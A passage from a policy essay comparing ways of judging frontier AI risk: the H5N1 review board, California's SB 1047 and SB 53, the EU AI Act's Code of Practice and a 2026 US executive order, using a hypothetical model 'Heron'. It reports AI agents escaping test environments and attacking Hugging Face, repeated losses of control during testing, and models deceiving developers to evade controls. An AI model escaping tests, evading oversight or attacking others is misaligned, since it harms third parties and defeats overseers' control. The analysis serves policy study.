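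The suspension continues until agencies issue their own guidance, due within 180 days of the policy, and set up the review system. The ban covers only federally funded research and exempts most purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new pathogens. Extending it to private laboratories would take a new law or regulations, so the power to withhold grants offers no model for controlling an AI company that pays for its own research.

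### When the details are the danger

Publishing the H5N1 papers could itself have caused harm, so somebody had to judge how dangerous the details were before anyone could decide what to disclose. A mining company, by contrast, can tell investors that nobody has tested the ground for ore without making the mine any more dangerous.

A full risk report on Heron could raise the same problem. It might list unrepaired software flaws that the model had found, or the exact wording that got requests for attack code past the filter. The developer could give a reviewer the full report in confidence and publish a shorter version. But if the developer alone chooses what to remove, it can hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. A reviewer who checks the cuts has to judge how much each passage would help an attacker. This is easier than judging the whole release, because she knows what the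 passage says and can ask what attackers already have. But reviewing only disclosure would still require some judgments about risk.

Sharing the details with only a limited group is also difficult. In March 2012, when the government had been working on the problem for about three months, the board urged it to create a secure way to do this for future research and warned that it would need one very soon. Officials would have had to decide which people in many countries legitimately needed the information, and the Dutch government had invoked European export controls over the H5N1 papers. An AI developer that wanted to warn every hospital about a flaw would have to trust thousands of people to keep it secret.

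Secrecy made the board's work harder to defend. Ehrlich writes that members could not respond to inaccurate leaks, or to criticism from people who had not read the papers, because they had sworn to keep the discussions confidential. If Heron's reviewer relies on evidence that she can't publish, outsiders will have trouble judging whether she decided carefully.

Delaying publication can sometimes reduce the conflict. NSABB suggested holding back a finding until countermeasures were widely available. Heron's developer could likewise publish the wording that defeated its filter after fixing the filter, and describe a software flaw after most users had installed the fix. Fixing the filter wouldn't help, though, if people had already downloaded Heron's weights.

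## California and other US states: published risk assessments that officials and auditors check

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers judged their risk but had no power over publication. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their own risk assessments but leaves release decisions to them.

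### The bill of 2024

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), usually called SB 1047, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, costing more than $100 million. A developer could not release such a model for commercial or public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

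Under the bill, a developer wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to release a model, so this wasn't approval regulation. The developer would have assessed its own model, recorded its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, added safeguards and released the model. It would then have had 30 days to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. If the attorney general thought the risk was unreasonable, he could have sued and asked a judge to stop the developer from offering the model. A judge would therefore have made the final decision about risk, probably after customers already had the model. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, such as changes to the computing threshold, but the board wouldn't have reviewed releases.

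The bill didn't define "unreasonable", but it listed what a judge should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how rigorously it had investigated the risks and whether its safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models. A judge could answer these questions without estimating the probability of a disaster. But comparing developers with each other would make weak tests look reasonable if every developer ran them.

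From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was complying with its duties. Those duties included the ban on unreasonable risk, so the auditor would almost certainly have had to form some view of the risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. Critics feared that it would stifle innovation and hurt developers of open-source models. Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (2025) reports that Newsom objected mainly because the bill covered all large models, regardless of risk, instead of focusing on high-risk models of every size.

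Meeting that objection would, if anything, require more risk assessment, because someone would have to work out which smaller models were dangerous. The objection doesn't imply that officials are unable to judge risk. The law Newsom signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the ban.

### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. One of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'", in which companies disclose what they are doing about risk and outsiders check.

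In their draft, the experts listed five subjects for disclosure, including safety protocols and tests before release, but said transparency alone would not make developers accountable, according to PYMNTS's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Report on Foundation Model Regulation* (2025). They also wanted independent risk assessments and suggested legal protection for outsiders who do safety research in the public interest. Jackson explains that developers don't always volunteer information about their testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024.

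Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned the report into a new bill, SB 53. A California Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. The bill did not require outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener predicted audits could return under the next governor.

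### The duties in SB 53

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model above the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

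Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of model weights. Officials can check disclosure by confirming that the framework covers all ten. They can also check that the company does what it promised, because the law requires it to comply with its own framework, which makes a formerly voluntary policy enforceable. But the law sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards, so officials can't reject a framework for being too weak. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

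These rules give companies a reason to be vague, because a vague promise is hard to break. SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. Much of the report is simple information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Officials can check that these items are present, but a developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the requirement by saying so. Nobody in government has to read the report before the release, and there is no waiting period like the one in securities law.

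The developer may also remove details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full safety protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 creates no such right, so officials may need a formal investigation to find out whether a developer hid an embarrassing result by claiming it was dangerous to publish.

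Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These confidential summaries could reach officials well before a release, but SB 53 gives officials no power to order another test or delay the release, even if they find a summary alarming.

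The ban on false statements gives officials more room to assess risk. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Enforcing the ban mostly means verifying statements, but it could also lead a judge to review adequacy, because the law excuses a good-faith statement only if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". To decide whether a developer could reasonably call a risk low, a judge would have to consider whether the evidence supported that conclusion. This review would happen after the release, however, and only if the attorney general had sued.

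Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the bar for reporting high because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. The law also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An incident report comes too late to affect the release of the model involved, but it may help people who review the next one.

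Employees who assess or manage these risks may warn the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" even when the company has broken no law, and the company may not punish them for it. They are probably officials' best source on whether a published statement is true. But if an employee reports a danger that the company has described accurately and handled according to its framework, the attorney general has no way to act on the warning under SB 53.

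A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. If Heron earned its $10 billion evenly over a year, its developer would make $1 million in less than an hour. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A judge could also have ordered the developer to stop, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

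### What officials could challenge in the Heron file

Suppose Heron is above the computing threshold and its developer is large enough for all of these duties to apply. Much of its file might still fall outside the law. The developer assessed how much Heron would help attackers, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal told Heron to shut down a hospital network and left it to work, a large enough disaster could count, but the same disaster probably wouldn't if he guided Heron through each step. SB 1047 would have covered both cases if the damage was large enough, because it included models that provide "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

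Now suppose the file does deal with attacks that Heron could carry out alone. What officials could do would depend on the problem they found:

| Problem in the file | Could officials challenge it under SB 53? | Level of review |
|---|---|---|
| The summary of results is missing | Yes | Disclosure check |
| The developer says it tested the version customers will get, but left out the code-running tool | Yes, unless the statement was both honest and reasonable | Verification |
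| Heron had only one attempt at each exercise | Only by arguing that "low" was misleading | Adequacy review |
| Heron passes the developer's threshold, but the developer adds no extra safeguards | Yes, if its framework required them | Verification |
| The threshold of 20 exercises is too high | No | Risk judgment |
| The developer reports a high risk and releases Heron anyway | No, unless its own framework forbids this | Risk judgment |

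Officials would probably learn about the missing tool only if an employee told them, because they would see a summary showing that Heron completed 6 of the 40 exercises, and SB 53 doesn't entitle them to the test logs. The developer could then reply that nobody had noticed the mistake, and the case would depend on whether it was reasonable not to check.

The developer might leave the single attempts out of the report, since it only has to summarise its assessment. If it included them, the attorney general could argue that "low" was misleading because a persistent attacker would succeed far more often. The developer might answer that other companies also test with single attempts. If a judge found that reasonable, the weak test would stand.

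Officials could enforce the threshold of 20 exercises only while the developer kept it. If Heron completed 22 in a later test, the developer could raise the threshold to 30, release the model without the extra safeguards, and publish the change with its justification up to 30 days later. The justification would have to be truthful, but officials wouldn't have to find it convincing.

### The shortage of verification

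Disclosure also fails if nobody can check whether it is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

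California has since started to build a profession of AI auditors who could do the checking. In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state give some of them a credential as "independent verification organizations". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

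From 2029, anyone who conducts a covered audit in California will have to register. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, and an audit firm may not assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the developer within the previous 12 months. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. But the two laws don't require any developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The main incentive to have one is that it can reduce a company's legal liability.

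A covered audit examines the controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, this would largely mean checking whether it followed its own framework and reported accurately. Auditors would find the missing code-running tool much more easily than officials reading a summary would, but they wouldn't have to decide whether 20 exercises was a sensible threshold. The governor's office describes the verification organizations more broadly, as bodies that can assess models "for safety and risk", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Even so, a developer that expected a bad verdict could decline to hire such an organization.

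New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that prohibition, and the final law resembles SB 53.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028, so developers can't choose to go unaudited. If the auditor only checked whether a company had followed its own framework, the audit would still be verification, and a company with a weak framework could pass every year. To find the framework itself too weak, the auditor would need a standard that the company hadn't written.

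### The evidence dilemma

The Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53 makes the fullest case for this model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. The earlier *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also described the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

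The argument is partly that the people who built Heron know better than any official which tests it might pass by luck, and that California would need years to hire enough specialists to design its own tests. Companies can also change their frameworks quickly. If developers discover that giving a model one attempt at each task understates its hacking ability, they can switch to repeated attempts the same week, whereas an official list of tests might take a year to amend. Over time, lawmakers could compare risk assessments and incident reports from several companies to see which practices worked.

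This is a good argument for making companies produce evidence, but a weaker one for letting them decide on releases while the evidence accumulates. A California Assembly analysis warned that waiting for stronger evidence might "make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities suddenly jumped.

The quality of the evidence will depend on decisions that California is still making. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Even if companies summarise their hacking tests truthfully, lawmakers could be unable to compare the results, because one company might count single attempts and another the best of 50. A state could require a common format without judging any company's risk, but someone would have to decide which test was worth standardising.

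Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening independent evaluation, making sure the state hears about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Several of them have helped to shape or run the law, which gives their view of its potential some weight but also means they are not neutral judges. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, co-led the 2025 expert report and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

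### When a company truthfully reports an unacceptable risk

Suppose Heron's developer publicly reports that the model could shut down many hospitals without human help, that the safeguards might fail, and that it is releasing the model because a rival will soon sell one just as dangerous. The tests are excellent and the report is entirely accurate. The release complies with SB 53 if the company's framework allows it to weigh risk against competition.

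The legislature seems to have known about this gap. It wrote in SB 53's findings that the law is intended to increase transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The law imposes no general duty to take that care.

Defenders of disclosure are probably right that no company would publish so blunt a report, because customers, investors and its own staff would revolt. But companies have published milder versions. TIME notes that Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025 although it said they might be able to help would-be terrorists create biological weapons. Releasing them may well have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company had to agree that the risk was acceptable.

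Developers might also choose easier tests because they must summarise any alarming result in public and fear a bad reaction. SB 53 requires a company to carry out the assessments in its framework, but the company writes that framework itself. Public pressure therefore works best when someone other than the developer sets the test.

A developer also can't report a danger it doesn't know about. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, an honest report from OpenAI the day before would have omitted the loss of control.

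### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over these events in November 2026. His office had said it was working to hold AI companies accountable under SB 53 and older consumer laws. But the California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), names two other grounds: the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance.

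The first claim is partly about truthfulness, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight when it did not. In the nuisance claim, Bonta asks the court to find that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. A judge would have to make that risk judgment under a law that has no threshold for AI.

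Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than the maximum under SB 53. He also wants injunctions, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

The case shows that verification is hard even after an attack. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but Bonta says it hasn't answered his office's detailed questions about those incidents. If he is right, an official with only a published summary would have learned very little. Because the case concerns tests inside a company, it doesn't show how a judge would treat a release like Heron's.

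### California's proposals to judge risk again

The attacks also changed Newsom's position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws, including some measures from the bill he had vetoed, such as outside evaluators and a way to shut models down in an emergency. His evidence seems to have come mostly from attacks on other organizations, not from the reports that SB 53 requires.

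In recommendations published that November, the agencies proposed that the state set minimum safety and security standards and that licensed auditors test whether developers met them during training and before and after release. This would fill the largest gap in SB 53, because Heron's developer could no longer set both the test and the passing score. Officials would make their risk judgment when they set the standards.

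Auditors' independence is a problem because developers would normally choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke an auditor's licence.

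Two of the proposed powers would require officials to judge risk directly. Officials could limit the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems if they considered the danger unacceptable. They could also order a company to shut down a model immediately, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the company could challenge the order in court and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

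The shutdown power would do little about Heron at release. The danger is that a customer may one day use Heron for an attack, and officials might have no compelling evidence that an attack was imminent until it had begun. They would need the minimum standards to act earlier.

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and stresses that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company couldn't, a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did. Wiblin also concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Unless lawmakers use an urgency measure or a special session, a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

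## The European Union: developers accept the risk and the AI Office can overrule them

European officials already have some of the powers that California's agencies recommended. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a frontier model decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. A developer that follows the Act's code of practice also sends its reasons to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a frontier model itself, demand safeguards and tell the developer to withdraw it.

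### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The legal definition, given in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that come specifically from the most powerful capabilities, significantly affect the European market and can spread at scale, such as threats to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

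Under Article 55, the developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, "assess and mitigate" its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The duty to mitigate goes further than SB 53, under which a company can accurately report a serious danger and do nothing about it. But the article doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

The Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. They state that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't follow it must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses under Article 55.

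Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

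### How a developer accepts a risk

A developer that has signed starts by identifying the risks. Heron's developer would always have to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers. It would also have to look for other risks.

The developer then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how it could lead to harm, and estimating how probable and how severe that harm would be. The full chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires the tests to match both the tools customers will have and likely attackers' skill at getting results from the model. Heron's developer broke the first rule when it left out the code-running tool, and probably the second when it gave the model only one attempt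 at each exercise. The AI Office could object to both without judging how dangerous Heron is.

Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one whose risk the developer has already properly accepted, or the developer has searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing tests as a source of uncertainty. The evaluators supply evidence, and the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

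The developer makes that decision using criteria already written into its safety framework. For each of the four listed risks, it defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. It also explains which safeguards each tier requires and why they would keep the risk acceptable. The threshold of 20 hacking exercises in Heron's framework could serve as a tier.

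The developer also has to allow a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. Heron completed 11 exercises with the code-running tool. If earlier models completed about five more when testers let them keep trying, and the developer expects better software to add another four after release, the margin would be nine. The developer would then have to treat Heron as if it had completed 20 and add the safeguards for that tier. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so another developer might choose a margin of three and add no safeguards.

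The developer can release the model if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it may not go ahead until it has added safeguards or restricted access and then reassessed the risk.

The AI Office receives the framework before the model report. The developer must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and send the Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the Office should have it about a week before customers get the model. The model report, which contains the test results and the detailed reasons for going ahead, is due by the time of release. The Office may let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version with the reasons straight away. Officials might therefore first read Heron's test results three weeks after criminals started using it.

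The report gives the AI Office much more information than a Californian official would get. It includes all the relevant test results, how the testers scored them, at least five random samples of what the model did in each test, and the conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The Office can use this material to do a proper adequacy review. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

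### When a capability stands in for a probability

Before the Code existed, companies already used capability thresholds, which define danger by what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely shouldn't exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. A risk threshold for Heron might limit how much its release could raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

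Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Anderljung, a coauthor, later helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, so the chapter's similar approach isn't independent support for the paper's recommendation.

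Some invented numbers show how the conversion works. Suppose Heron's release may add no more than 0.1 per cent to the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack. The developer expects 20 criminal groups to try to use the model each year and one in ten to get past the filter, so two groups would get its full help. Each of those two may then have at most a 0.05 per cent chance of causing such an attack because of Heron:

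20 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

The developer asks experts how capable a model must be to give a criminal group that chance. If they say such a model would complete about 20 of the 40 exercises, the threshold becomes 20. Testers can check that number in a few days, but nobody can observe a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent.

But the threshold of 20 is right only while the other numbers stay the same. If the developer publishes Heron's weights, all 20 groups can remove the filter, and the added probability for a model at the threshold rises to 1 per cent, ten times the limit, even though the model's score doesn't change. The threshold can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause great harm and gave little thought to how likely that was, although attackers may lack access to the model and defenders may be well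 prepared.

Capability thresholds also make it hard to compare one danger with another. A company could set its biology threshold at a level that carries ten times the risk of its hacking threshold and never notice, because the first is measured in correct laboratory plans and the second in completed break-ins. With risk thresholds, the company could express both risks in expected deaths or dollars.

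Even with good measurements, officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators in established industries set on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. British regulators considered one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss agency's figure for fixed installations and tunnels was one in 100 billion. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, even though both fields have far better accident records than AI has.

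Under the Code, the developer must define tiers by capability and also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* considers this an improvement on the usual practice of only comparing test results with capability thresholds. However, the estimate can be in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high impact". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a useful standard, that evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two evaluators could easily disagree on whether Heron's risk is "moderate" unless the developer says which probabilities and losses the word covers.

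The chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but concludes only that developers should consider where current trends in AI research and use are leading when they identify risks. They don't have to keep a model off the market until someone has proved it safe, so Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids every option doesn't apply.

The developer still has a financial reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step towards a disaster, so that no one person can control the overall estimate. They also accept that regulators may need to make their own estimates. Governments know things that developers don't, such as how many hostile groups there are and which power grids are vulnerable. In Europe, national governments hold much of that intelligence, so the AI Office would have to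 ask them for it.

### When the Commission can overrule a developer

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Whether the developer must first have broken a rule depends on which power the Commission uses.

| Power | Condition in the Act | Does it require a breach? |
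|---|---|---|
| Test a model to check compliance | The information already gathered is insufficient | No |
| Test a model to investigate systemic risk | None beyond consulting the board that advises on the Act | No |
| Demand safeguards | The Commission's tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | No |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" | The article doesn't say |
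| Fine the developer | The developer intentionally or negligently broke a rule or failed to comply with a request | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the two grounds for testing a model. It gives alerts from a scientific panel as a typical reason for investigating a risk, but the AI Office doesn't have to wait for one. *Article 93* then allows the Commission to demand safeguards based on what the tests showed about the risk. If the Office gave Heron more attempts and it completed 30 of the 40 exercises, the Commission could tell the developer to strengthen the filter, even if the developer had followed the Code exactly.

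The grounds for withdrawal are less clear. Article 93 lists withdrawal separately and gives no ground for it, so on a plain reading the Commission can order it because it considers the model too dangerous. A developer could reply by citing one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its aims. That recital describes all these measures as ways of enforcing the developer's obligations, which may suggest that the Commission must first find a breach (reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

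The dispute would probably make little difference in most cases. The developer has a legal duty to mitigate systemic risk, so if the Commission thinks Heron is still too dangerous, it can usually argue that the developer has breached that duty. Either way, the two sides would argue about how large the risk is and how much is acceptable.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, so a "request" to withdraw a model is close to an order. It can't fine a developer just because its model is dangerous. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or about 22 days of Heron's revenue if the model earned $10 billion a year. The developer can respond to the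 Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so none of this amounts to approval regulation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't rule that out, but it doesn't require the developer to wait for an evaluation, so the release goes ahead if the Office does nothing.

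The lack of a veto before release matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the Commission couldn't recall them in practice. For such a release, the Office would have to act within about a week of receiving the framework, probably before it had seen the test results.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

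One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other set covered copyright and transparency and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in the dialogues. The requests don't mean that the recipients have broken the law.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked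 an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. That deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the involvement. The Office would also need its own tests to find dangers missing from a model report.

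By 9 November the Office was still studying the replies to its first requests, and Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step. No decision to restrict a model or fine a developer had been reported, so nobody has yet seen how the Commission would judge a risk that a developer had accepted. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This would be a bad rule for reviewers, because it would reward companies for describing their models as safe.

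### Objections from both sides

When Meta refused to sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about uncertainty, since a company can follow every measure and still be found to have broken the law. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. A fixed list of tests would give companies more certainty but would quickly go out of date.

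Developers also argue that general-purpose models are like electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept this difficulty but compare it to ordinary liability law, which doesn't hold people responsible for every distant effect of their actions. Officials can likewise limit a threshold to certain harms, especially single large disasters for which no company further down the chain could be held responsible. The Code does roughly this by listing four risks.

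The people who led the drafting also share the industry's worry that the rules could cover too many models. In a statement published with the chapter, they write that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but that hundreds of models may pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one, so that the rules cover only the most advanced models.

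People who want stricter control can object that the developer still sets its own tiers and decides whether its own model is safe enough. AI Frontiers replies that companies have to choose the unacceptable level of capability in advance, which leaves them less discretion when a launch is near. That limit is weaker than it seems because a company can revise its tiers before the next release. But the company must explain the change to the AI Office and keep its framework in line with the state of the art. The Office could reject a weak explanation, which California's officials can't do.

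Whether the AI Office would notice a problem depends on its staff. The drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and thought it needed to recruit like Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts far more than government normally does and has hired them from the leading AI companies. They also asked for an anonymous channel for developers' employees to report problems.

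## The White House review of 2026: government testing under secret criteria

The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and kept it secret, whereas the European law under which the Commission might withdraw a model is public. By August, the US government had issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off its newest models for almost three weeks, and had asked OpenAI to limit a launch. It did both even though the president's order on testing disclaims any power to license models.

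### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it directs agencies to defend government networks and help hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

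Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners" and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

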